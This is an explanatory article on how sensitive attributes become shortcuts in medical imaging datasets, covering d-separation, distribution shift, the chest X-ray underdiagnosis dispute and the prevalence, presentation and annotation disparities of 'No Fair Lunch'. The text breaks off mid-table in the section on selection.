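# How datasets turn sensitive information into a shortcut to the label: prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities

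## Causal graphs, d-separation and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new cases, such as assigning a diagnosis to an X-ray image. The examples usually contain more information than the task needs. A medical scan can show signs of the patient's sex, age or race, or of the hospital that took it, as well as signs of disease. If that extra information correlates with the diagnosis in the training data, the classifier may learn to rely on it, and may then make more mistakes on some groups of patients than on others. Researchers call the group a person belongs to, such as their sex, race, age band or hospital, a "sensitive attribute".

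In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to how datasets come about. They describe three basic ways that sensitive information becomes useful for predicting a label: the attribute can affect how common the condition is, how it appears in the image, or how people label it. Their argument relies on d-separation, a rule from the 1980s for reading off a causal graph which variables must be independent of each other, and on the idea of a shortcut, which comes from research into why neural networks with excellent test scores fail in practice.

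### What an arrow means

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Such diagrams go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who developed path analysis in the 1920s. The appendix to *No Fair Lunch* has an example with four variables, in which arrows run from age to both bladder cancer and deafness, and from cigarette consumption to bladder cancer.

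An arrow from smoking to bladder cancer means that changing how much people smoke, while leaving everything else alone, would change the rate of bladder cancer. There is no arrow back, because developing cancer does not make people smokers. A correlation between smoking and cancer is symmetric, so it cannot show which way the arrow points. An arrow represents a *direct* cause only relative to the variables in the graph (*Causal Models*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). For example, adding a variable for damage to the bladder wall could replace the single arrow with one from smoking to damage and another from damage to cancer.

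The missing arrows matter at least as much. By definition, each variable is a function of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) plus random noise unrelated to the noise in the other variables. The example has no arrow between age and cigarette consumption, so anyone who uses the graph assumes that neither affects the other and that no hidden third factor affects both. This is doubtful for real populations, because smoking habits differ between generations, and a graph for real data would probably need to connect the two.

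These diagrams are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) point out in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* that the arrows need not be causal. A DAG can simply summarize which variables are independent of which, and several DAGs with differently oriented arrows usually fit the same data. Reading the arrows as causal is a further assumption, which whoever draws the graph has to justify from knowledge of the subject.

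### Independence and the three shapes of path

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. They are *conditionally* independent given a third if this holds among cases that share the same value of the third. In symbols, $U$ and $V$ are independent given $C$, written $U \perp V \mid C$, if

$$P(U, V \mid C) = P(U \mid C)\,P(V \mid C)$$

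for every value of $C$ that can occur. To condition on $C$ is to hold its value fixed. A statistician may do this deliberately, by comparing only people of the same age. It can also happen without anyone intending it, when a dataset contains only people who came to a particular clinic.

A path is a sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and passes through no variable twice. For example, deafness ← age → bladder cancer ← cigarette consumption is a path even though its arrows point in different directions. A path is open if it can carry a statistical association between its ends, and blocked otherwise. Whether it is open depends on the variables in the middle, and the arrows on either side of a middle variable can be arranged in three ways.

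In a **chain**, the arrows pass through the middle variable in the same direction. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013; originally from 1988) gives the example rain → wet pavement → slipping. The chain is open, so people slip more on rainy days. Conditioning on the state of the pavement blocks the chain, because once we know the pavement is wet, learning that it rained gives no further reason to expect a fall.

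In a **fork**, the middle variable causes both of its neighbours, as age does in deafness ← age → bladder cancer. This path is also open. Deaf people have more bladder cancer than hearing people because they are older on average. Conditioning on age blocks the path, so among seventy-year-olds, deaf people have no more bladder cancer than hearing people. Statisticians call age a confounder, and one who failed to control for it might think the link between deafness and cancer was clinically interesting.

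In a **collider**, by contrast, two arrows point into the middle variable, as in age → bladder cancer ← cigarette consumption. This path is blocked by default, and since no other path joins age and smoking, the two are independent in the population. Conditioning on bladder cancer opens the path. A researcher who studied only bladder cancer patients would therefore find age and smoking associated, but would be wrong to conclude that one influences the other.

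An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 4,000 people are split equally among young non-smokers, young smokers, old non-smokers and old smokers, whose risks of bladder cancer are 4%, 12%, 12% and 20% respectively. The four groups then produce 40, 120, 120 and 200 patients. Smokers make up 75% of the young patients (120 of 160) but only 62.5% of the old patients (200 of 320), even though age and smoking were unrelated in the population. This effect is usually called "explaining away". Old age already partly explains a patient's cancer, so there is less reason to suspect smoking.

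Conditioning on a descendant of the collider, meaning any variable further down the arrows, also opens the path. Geiger and Pearl add a broken pipe to their example as a second cause of wet pavement. Rain and broken pipes are generally unrelated, but they become related for an observer who learns that the pavement is wet. The same happens if the observer learns only that somebody has slipped and broken a leg, because the fall is evidence that the pavement is wet. In medical data, conditioning on a descendant is more common than conditioning on the collider itself. Selecting patients on something the disease brings about, such as referral to a specialist, is enough to create a false association, even without selecting on the disease itself.

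| Shape | Before conditioning | After conditioning on the middle variable |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: $U \rightarrow M \rightarrow V$ | open | blocked |
| Fork: $U \leftarrow M \rightarrow V$ | open | blocked |
| Collider: $U \rightarrow M \leftarrow V$ | blocked | open (also after conditioning on a descendant of $M$) |

The first two rows are identical, so a chain and a fork produce the same pattern of independences in the data, while a collider produces a different one.

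### The d-separation criterion

Longer paths combine these shapes, and d-separation (the "d" stands for "directional") is the rule for dealing with them. Let $C$ be the set of variables conditioned on. The set $C$ blocks a path if at least one of two things is true:

- the path contains a collider, and neither that collider nor any of its descendants is in $C$;
- the path contains a variable that is not a collider on it, and that variable is in $C$.

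$C$ d-separates $U$ and $V$ if it blocks every path between them. A path is blocked if it is blocked at any one node, however long it is.

In the smoking example, the only path between deafness and cigarette consumption is deafness ← age → bladder cancer ← cigarette consumption. Without conditioning, the collider at bladder cancer blocks this path, so the two variables are independent. Conditioning on bladder cancer, by looking only at cancer patients, opens the collider. Because age is also open, deafness and cigarette consumption become associated, although neither causes the other. Comparing cancer patients of the same age blocks the path again at age. Most people would not get all three cases right by intuition, which is why a mechanical rule is useful.

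*Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013), another 1988 conference paper that went online in 2013, proved that the rule is sound, meaning that every independence read off the graph with it holds. Geiger and Pearl credit the definition to a 1985 paper by Judea Pearl and the first proof to work by Thomas Verma in 1986. The proof orders the variables so that causes come before their effects. For each variable, it then lists a set of earlier variables given which the variable is independent of all the other earlier ones. The graph has an arrow from each member of that set to the variable. This graph displays many independences that were not on the list, and Verma and Pearl showed that each of them follows from the list by four elementary axioms. One of these is symmetry, the axiom that if $U$ is independent of $V$ given $C$, then $V$ is independent of $U$ given $C$.

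Geiger and Pearl proved the converse, that every independence that follows from the list appears in the graph as a d-separation. No other rule could therefore derive more independences from the same assumptions. But if the list is wrong, the independences derived from it can be wrong too. For example, if the graph omits a common cause of two variables, they can be d-separated in the graph even though they are dependent.

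### Why an open path proves less than a blocked one

If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent in any distribution that fits the graph. If at least one path is open, they may be dependent, but concluding that they are requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that the only independences in the data are those the graph implies.

Faithfulness can fail when two open paths cancel. Baer and colleagues describe a case with four variables, in which $V_1$ affects $V_4$ once through $V_2$ and once through $V_3$:

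$$V_2 = 3V_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad V_3 = 2V_1 + \varepsilon_3, \qquad V_4 = -2V_2 + 3V_3 + \varepsilon_4$$

where each $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives $-6V_1$ by one route and $+6V_1$ by the other. What remains is $V_4 = 3\varepsilon_3 - 2\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_4$, in which $V_1$ no longer appears. The two variables are independent in spite of two open paths between them.

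Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, first published in 1995, proved that independences not implied by the graph are vanishingly rare. For a given graph over discrete variables, such an independence holds only if the probabilities satisfy a particular polynomial equation. The solutions of that equation fill no volume in the space of possible probabilities, just as a line fills no area in a plane, so probabilities picked at random from a smooth distribution have zero chance of satisfying it. For that reason, most authors assume faithfulness without much discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a methodological reason to prefer graphs that imply the observed independences, rather than as a truth about causation.

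The theorem is less reassuring for real data, as Meek noted. Near violations are a problem there because two paths that almost cancel leave a weak dependence, which a finite sample may not distinguish from independence.

The invented cancer ward shows how easily an association can disappear from a selected sample. If the risk for old smokers were 36% instead of 20%, smoking would triple the risk at every age. The ward would then have 480 old patients, of whom 360 (75%) smoke, the same share as among the young. Age and smoking would not be associated among the patients, even though the collider is open. They would still be associated among people without cancer, so strictly speaking this does not violate faithfulness, but a hospital dataset that contains only patients would not show that association. An open path means that an association can arise, but its size, and sometimes its presence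 in a given sample, has to be checked in the data.

### Ordinary training, distribution shift and shortcuts

What turns an open path into a problem for a classifier is the way classifiers learn. Ordinary training, known technically as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, adjusts a model $f$ so as to make its average error over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

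Here $x_i$ is an input such as an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a penalty for predicting badly. Minimizing the average error favors any feature that lowers it, whichever path connects that feature to the label.

Developers normally test a model on examples split off at random from the same collection as the training data. Training and test examples are then independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees for this situation, but far weaker ones under distribution shift, when the cases a model is used on follow a different distribution from the training data. This can happen when a model is used at another hospital with different scanners, patients or diagnostic habits.

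A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not expected to predict it where the model will be used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when position no longer matched the label, because it had learned only where the shapes were. Judging by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have solved the original task, so no IID test can show which of these rules a network has learned.

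Shape is the right answer in this example only because people want it to be. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird. The background is a shortcut if the task is to recognise birds by their bodies, but it is the relevant feature if the task is to recognise them by habitat. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the intended use, and for sensitive attributes, choosing that use is partly an ethical decision.

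Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. In a causal graph this is a fork, token ← hospital → pneumonia. The fork is open, so the token predicts the disease, and a network trained in the ordinary way learns to use it. At a new hospital with an unfamiliar token and a different rate of pneumonia, what the network learned about tokens no longer helps it detect the disease.

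Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, measured the effect with a sensitive attribute, sex. From CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, they selected training images in which sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) went together 95% of the time, so nearly all the images showed either men with an effusion or women without one. They scored the trained network by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so chance is 50%. The network reached 79% on CheXpert's own test set and did equally well on a version in which sex and effusion were unrelated. When the researchers reversed the link, so that most patients with an effusion were women, its AUROC fell to 46%.

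The drop is hard to explain unless the network was using sex, but the set-up favoured the shortcut. A 95% link is far stronger than most real datasets contain, and the researchers also trained the network to predict sex alongside the diagnosis, an added incentive to extract that information that an ordinary diagnostic model would not have. The equal scores on the first two test sets also show that a test can miss a shortcut if it only removes the link between sex and disease. Here, the network's dependence on sex appeared only when the link was reversed.

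A correlation in the data does not show that a model relies on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses "spurious correlation" for a link between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task, and "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on that link. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds that being able to recover a patient's group or hospital from a model's internal representation does not show that the model uses it for the diagnosis. Establishing reliance requires experiments like the one with reversed test data. D-separation applies only to the data and shows when a dataset can make sensitive features informative about the label. Jones and colleagues start from a dataset in which the features caused by the sensitive attribute add no information about the label once the features caused by the disease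 are known. They then ask which arrows, added to the causal graph, would break that independence.

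## Group differences treated as shifts in the data, 2012 to 2022

Most of the ideas in that derivation were in print by 2022, largely in work on why a model trained on one hospital's data fails at another hospital. A dispute over chest X-rays then showed that the same explanations apply to groups of patients within a single dataset.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) called a prediction task *causal* if the input $X$ causes the output $Y$, and *anticausal* if $Y$ causes $X$. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal because the digit the writer intends, which is the label, causes the pixels in the image. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalled noticing that classifiers seemed to solve anticausal problems more often than causal ones.

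The direction matters if we assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic transcripts. The basic machinery is probably much the same across species even though their genomes differ, so a model that has learned it has a fair chance of working on a new species.

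In a causal task, the quantity a classifier estimates, $P(Y \mid X)$, is itself the mechanism, and a change in the mix of inputs leaves it alone. In an anticausal task the mechanism is $P(X \mid Y)$, and the classifier's target follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

The target now depends on $P(Y)$, how common each label is. Suppose a sign on an X-ray appears in 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. At a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, a patient with the sign has a 47% chance of having the disease. At a hospital where 40% have it, the chance is 84%, although the disease looks the same in both places. Diagnosis from a scan usually has this structure, because the disease changes the body and the scan records the change.

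The theory also predicts when semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a small labelled dataset, can help. Unlabelled inputs provide information only about $P(X)$. Under the assumption, this information doesn't help estimate $P(Y \mid X)$ in a causal task, but it may in an anticausal one. Schölkopf and colleagues compared results from three earlier studies and found support for this prediction, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) mentions similar results for language processing. None of this evidence concerns fairness, but it suggests that causal direction matters in practice.

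The 2012 analysis covered one cause and one effect, with no hidden common causes. A patient's sex or hospital can affect both the disease and the image, so an account of group bias needs more variables.

### Five ways in which datasets differ

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) applied the distinction to medical images. Their test is whether the label could have come out differently if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A mole's biopsy result would stay the same, so predicting it from a photograph is anticausal. A dermatologist's visual verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" could change, so predicting that verdict is causal. Labels extracted from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

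They then sorted the ways training data can differ from the data a model is later used on. Their graphs include the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly and images measure imperfectly. Each type of shift changes one part of the graph.

| Shift | Task | What differs between the datasets | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | causal | $P(\text{anatomy})$ | ages, diets, ethnicities | often none needed, if the training data cover the new population |
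| Annotation | causal | $P(\text{label} \mid \text{image})$ | grading scales, annotators' experience | relabelling |
| Prevalence | anticausal | $P(\text{label})$ | balance of cases and controls | reweighting |
| Manifestation | anticausal | $P(\text{anatomy} \mid \text{label})$ | how the disease shows in the body | none without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | either | $P(\text{image} \mid \text{anatomy})$ | scanners, resolution, protocols | harmonising the images |

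Prevalence shift is the easiest shift to correct in anticausal tasks. If an epidemiological study gives the disease rate in the new population, developers can weight each training example's loss by $P_{\text{new}}(y)/P_{\text{train}}(y)$, so that the training set behaves as if it had the new rate. No such ratio exists for annotation shift, because the same image would be labeled differently in the training and new populations, and the images alone do not show which label is right.

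Patient selection can produce the same shifts. Selecting patients by diagnosis, as hospital admission does, changes the prevalence. Selecting them by how their scans look resembles a population or acquisition shift. If selection depends on both, it conditions on a collider and can create an association that the wider population lacks.

Castro and colleagues compared a training set with a place of deployment. If two groups of patients are compared instead, three of their shifts become the mechanisms of *No Fair Lunch*. Prevalence and annotation keep their names, and manifestation is renamed presentation. Acquisition shift and population shift are not separate categories in the later scheme. A scanner mark unrelated to the disease counts as a sensitive feature when the attribute is the hospital, and a scanner that changes how the disease looks contributes to a presentation disparity. Castro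 and colleagues had defined population shift for causal tasks, whereas Jones and colleagues concentrated on tasks in which the label derives from the disease.

### Fair and unfair pathways

A causal graph can show how a group difference arises, but not whether anyone should object to it. Research on causal fairness provided a way to express that judgement by distinguishing between the paths along which a sensitive attribute $A$ may affect a decision, some of which people may regard as legitimate.

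Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) gives an example in which $A$ affects an outcome $Y$ directly and through two other variables, $M$ and $L$. The direct effect and the effect through $M$ count as unfair, but the effect through $L$ alone does not. Because $M$ also influences $L$, the observed value of $L$ contains part of the unfair effect, so deleting $A$ and $M$ from the data would not fully remove it. Chiappa instead predicts what would have happened if $A$ had taken a reference value along the unfair paths and kept the person's actual value along the fair ones.

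*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) defines the resulting path-specific criterion as one that counts only causal effects through unfair paths. Counterfactual fairness is stricter and treats every path from $A$ to the decision as unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) presents counterfactual fairness as a special case of the path-specific criterion.

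The mathematics cannot determine which paths are unfair. Jones and colleagues, who cite Chiappa for the distinction, suggest imagining an unbiased deployment setting and asking whether the path would still exist. For example, if doctors used to underdiagnose one group and we do not expect that to continue, the path from group to label is unfair. This turns a question about fairness into one about dataset shift between the biased training data and a possibly hypothetical dataset without the unfair paths. But people may disagree about what the unbiased setting looks like.

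### The underdiagnosis dispute

In December 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that standard X-ray classifiers wrongly classified patients as healthy more often in groups that medicine has historically served badly. They used three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (112,120). They also pooled all three into a fourth dataset. On each dataset, they trained the same type of network five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

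The study focused on the label "no finding", which applies when none of the disease labels is positive. Writing $Y = 1$ for "no finding" and $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction, the underdiagnosis rate of a group is the label's false-positive rate:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid \text{group},\, Y = 0)$$

The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labels as healthy. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. Only MIMIC-CXR recorded race and insurance, so the findings about those attributes come from one Boston hospital. In ChestX-ray14, the rate was highest among men and patients over 80. The researchers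 attributed this partly to small numbers, and noted that the NIH hospital admits patients only if they have an illness under study there.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more false "no finding" predictions generally had fewer errors in the other direction, where a model reports disease in a patient recorded as healthy. They concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups, since a model that was simply less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. They acknowledged that their labels came from clinical records, which may contain underdiagnosis by doctors, and that nobody had checked how well the software that extracts labels from reports works for different groups.

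Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that this pattern has several possible causes. The datasets plausibly combine population shift, prevalence shift and annotation shift between groups. In CheXpert, the label "no finding" is attached to 7% of images of White women over 40 and 9% of images of both Asian and Black women of that age. For women under 40, the figures are 15% for White women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women. A model that learns that young patients are more often healthy will give them higher "no finding" scores. With the same cut-off for everyone, it will then classify more young patients as healthy, missing more of those who are ill and falsely diagnosing fewer of those who are not. Error rates that move in opposite directions are therefore evidence against random noise, but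 they could result from either mislabelling or a difference in prevalence.

These shifts need different remedies. Under population and prevalence shift, the relation between image and disease can stay the same across groups, so resampling, reweighting or adjusted cut-offs can correct the disparity. If doctors have systematically missed disease in one group, similar images carry different labels across groups. Bernhardt and colleagues thought relabelling the images was the most effective remedy in that case, and perhaps the only one.

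They also objected to the test data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each dataset at random, so the test set would contain the same kind of mislabelling as the training set. Suppose 1,000 patients in a group are ill and their doctors recorded 200 of them as healthy. A model that detected every illness would appear to make 200 mistakes, while one that reproduced the doctors' omissions exactly would appear to make none. Measured disparities are therefore weak evidence of underdiagnosis unless the test labels are largely correct. But if they are, the training labels should be too, since they come from the same source. Even apart from group bias, the labels were noisy. When CheXpert's creators compared their automatic labels with radiologists' readings, "no finding" scored only 0.76 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect agreement.

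The objection is strong as a point about causes but weaker against the practical warning, and Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair. A patient whom the model wrongly labels healthy may wait longer for care, whatever the reason for the error. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where prevalence differs. They had also considered separate cut-offs for each group, but these would require knowing each patient's group, would become unreliable for small intersecting groups, and could equalise one error rate while widening the gap in the other.

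*Nature Medicine* also published a second comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* by Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022). The original authors replied to both comments there the same year.

### Reading race from X-rays

A model can treat groups differently only if its input carries some information about them. Radiologists do not normally know a patient's race from a scan, so it was unclear whether race could serve as a shortcut in medical imaging. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can identify race from such images. The 2021 preprint, *Reading Race*, reported AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for recognising self-reported Black patients from chest X-rays. Models trained at one hospital and tested at another still reached 0.96 to 0.98. AUROCs were lower for hand X-rays (0.91) and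 mammography studies (0.84).

The team could not find what the networks were using to predict race. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.55, and from the patient's diseases at most 0.61. With bone density information suppressed in the images, the networks still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 on CheXpert. The result does not extend to every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and generalised poorly across institutions. Those researchers attributed the race predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large cohorts.

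Whether *diagnostic* models use race is a separate question. Banerjee, Gichoya and their colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze all but its final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race from the frozen features. The new layer predicted race with an AUROC of 0.86. They concluded in the preprint that diagnostic models were likely to pick up racial cues and use them in their decisions.

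*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) showed that being able to predict race from a network's features does not establish that the network uses race to diagnose. Its controls, described in a 2021 preprint, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, included two networks that had learned nothing about diagnosis. On CheXpert, a new final layer predicted race with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79 when added to a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 when added to one with random weights. A network trained to detect disease gave 0.78 to 0.80.

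Glocker and colleagues then trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as the ordinary diagnostic model, which suggests that explicit information about race and sex added little. They also identified the perpendicular directions along which the network's internal features varied most. Sex dominated the first direction and disease the second, while race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. A final layer could therefore predict disease largely without using information about race. Statistical tests still found some associations between race and the diagnostic outputs, and the researchers warned that visual inspection might miss weak ones. They concluded that they had found no strong evidence that the models used race, directly or indirectly.

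The same study is relevant to the underdiagnosis dispute. At a cut-off that gave an overall false-positive rate of 20%, the false-positive rate for "no finding" was 3 percentage points higher among Black patients in CheXpert and 5 points higher in MIMIC-CXR. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other, which suggested that the make-up of the test sets was responsible. They therefore resampled the test images so that racial groups had equal weight and similar ages and disease rates. The "no finding" gaps then seemed to disappear in CheXpert and shrank considerably in MIMIC-CXR.

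Age probably explains much of the racial gap. Black patients in CheXpert were 5 to 8 years younger on average than the other groups, and younger patients' scores tended towards "no finding". Changing disease rates alone would not alter error rates calculated separately for ill and healthy patients. If age is the explanation, resampling accounts for much of the racial gap but leaves the age gap unexplained, so a young patient with a disease may still be more likely to be classified as healthy.

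Resampling did not remove every racial gap. In CheXpert, the models were still worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients, with a lower AUROC as well as different error rates. A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the lower AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. Glocker and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they listed scarce data and label noise among the possible causes. Label noise includes systematic misdiagnosis of some groups, which resampling cannot correct.

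Later studies found similar patterns in newer models. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extended the frozen-network test to eye and skin images and again recovered age, race and sex from the features of diagnostic models. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, the "no finding" false-positive rate of a model trained on images and text differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. It is still harder to establish what causes such gaps than to show that they exist. The systematic review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* classed 19% of the instances of bias it found in the literature as label or annotation bias. That figure measures how often researchers report the problem, and the reviewers caution against reading it as a share of the observed disparities.

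## The three pathways derived from d-separation, 2023

To work out how group differences can arise within a dataset, Jones and colleagues began *No Fair Lunch* with a causal graph in which a patient's group does not help predict the label, then added arrows to it.

### The no-bias condition

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, illustrate the variables with a program that classifies skin lesions from photographs. If its task is to find malignant lesions, the five variables are:

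- $A$, the sensitive attribute: the patient's self-reported race;
- $Z$, the underlying condition: whether the lesion really is malignant, which nobody observes directly;
- $Y$, the label: the diagnosis recorded in the dataset, which may be wrong;
- $X_Z$, the task-relevant features: the parts of the image that the condition causes, here the look of the lesion;
- $X_A$, the sensitive features: the parts of the image that the attribute causes, here the pigmentation of the skin.

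$X_Z$ and $X_A$ are patterns that a network can respond to, but a photograph does not come divided into them. Both may affect the same pixels, since pigment colours the lesion as well as the skin around it. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) divide inputs similarly in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* and point out that an algorithm usually has to separate the parts.

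Jones and colleagues call a dataset unbiased if

$$P(Y \mid X_Z) = P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A)$$

for every combination of values. Someone who had already examined the lesion would then learn nothing more about the recorded diagnosis from the colour of the skin. In the notation for conditional independence, this is $Y \perp X_A \mid X_Z$. The 2023 version also conditions both sides on selection into the dataset, which Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, leave out of their restatement.

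This no-bias condition is a property of the dataset. A model with no error on biased data would still reproduce the bias. A badly trained model can make more mistakes on one group even if its dataset satisfies the condition, which Jones and colleagues call algorithmic bias, as opposed to dataset bias.

### A graph without a shortcut

In the simplest graph that satisfies the condition, $A$ causes only $X_A$, while $Z$ causes both $X_Z$ and $Y$:

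$$A \rightarrow X_A \qquad\qquad X_Z \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

The graph has two disconnected parts, with $X_A$ in one and $Y$ in the other. No path connects them, even if we ignore the direction of the arrows, so d-separation implies that $X_A$ and $Y$ are independent given $X_Z$ for any probability distribution compatible with the graph.

An invented dataset puts numbers on this. It contains 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 20% of each group are ill. The label records the illness correctly, and $X_A$ reveals the group without error. $X_Z$ is a single feature that appears in 80% of the ill and 10% of the well. In each group, 160 of the 200 ill people and 80 of the 800 well people therefore have the feature, so

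$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{feature}) = \frac{160}{160+80} \approx 0.67$$

Among people without the feature, 40 of 760 are ill, or about 5%. A model that has learned these proportions gives anyone with the feature a 67% chance of being ill. Taking the group into account would not change either figure.

Wrong labels do not necessarily violate the condition. Suppose doctors miss 30% of the illnesses in both groups, regardless of whether the patient has the feature. Among people with the feature, the share labelled as ill then falls to 47% in each group. A model trained on these labels will underestimate everyone's risk, but knowing a patient's group still does not help predict the label.

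### Adding one arrow from the attribute

$A$ already has an arrow to $X_A$, so the three other variables it could affect directly are $Z$, $X_Z$ and $Y$. Adding an arrow from $A$ to any one of them joins the two pieces of the graph and creates exactly one path from $X_A$ to $Y$.

| Added arrow | Resulting path | Why it is open given $X_Z$ | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A \rightarrow Z$ | $X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$ | fork at $A$ and chain at $Z$, neither held fixed | prevalence disparity |
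| $A \rightarrow X_Z$ | $X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow X_Z \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$ | collider at $X_Z$, which is held fixed | presentation disparity |
| $A \rightarrow Y$ | $X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow Y$ | fork at $A$, not held fixed | annotation disparity |

In a **prevalence disparity**, the condition is more common in one group than in another, so $P(Z \mid A)$ differs. Conditioning on $X_Z$ does not block the path, because a lesion's appearance usually leaves some doubt about $Z$, and knowing the group reduces that doubt. If the feature appeared in all patients with the condition and in none of those without it, no doubt would remain, and a model would gain nothing from $X_A$ however much the prevalence differed. D-separation cannot detect this exception to faithfulness, because the rule does not depend on how strongly the variables are related.

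In a **presentation disparity**, the same condition produces different features in different groups, so $P(X_Z \mid Z, A)$ depends on $A$. The collider at $X_Z$ normally blocks the path, but the no-bias condition holds $X_Z$ fixed, which opens it. This is explaining away, as in the example of age, smoking and bladder cancer. If many healthy members of one group have the feature for other reasons, belonging to that group partly explains the feature, so it is weaker evidence of illness.

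Without conditioning on $X_Z$, however, the path stays blocked, so $X_A$ and $Y$ are unrelated in the dataset as a whole. Each group therefore has the same share of positive labels, even though the group affects how an image should be interpreted.

In an **annotation disparity**, people with the same condition receive different labels depending on their group, so $P(Y \mid Z, A)$ varies with $A$. The path from group to label does not pass through the disease or its features. It therefore stays open even if the illness is perfectly visible in the image, because the model has to predict the annotators' labels.

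### Shortcuts created by selection

A shortcut can also appear without any of the three arrows, because of who gets into the dataset. Let $S$ stand for selection, with an arrow into it from every variable that affects a person's chance of inclusion. When two variables affect selection, $S$ is a collider between them, and any analysis of the dataset conditions on $S$.

Jones and colleagues give the example of a dermatology dataset that contains only patients with access to a clinic, where access varies by race. If race alone affected who was included, $S$ would not be a collider and no path would open. But people probably also go to a clinic because something is wrong with their skin. Selection then depends on both $A$ and $Z$, which opens the path

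$$X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow S \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

To see the effect in the invented dataset, suppose the first group is complete but some members of the second are missing. The table gives the second group's numbers under four patterns of selection.

| Who remains in the second group | Ill, with feature | Well, with feature | Ill, without | Well, without | Share ill | $P(Y=1 \mid \text{feature})$ |
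|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 160 | 80 | 40 | 720 | 20% | 0.67 |
| half of everyone | 80 | 40 | 20 | 360 | 20% | 0.67 |
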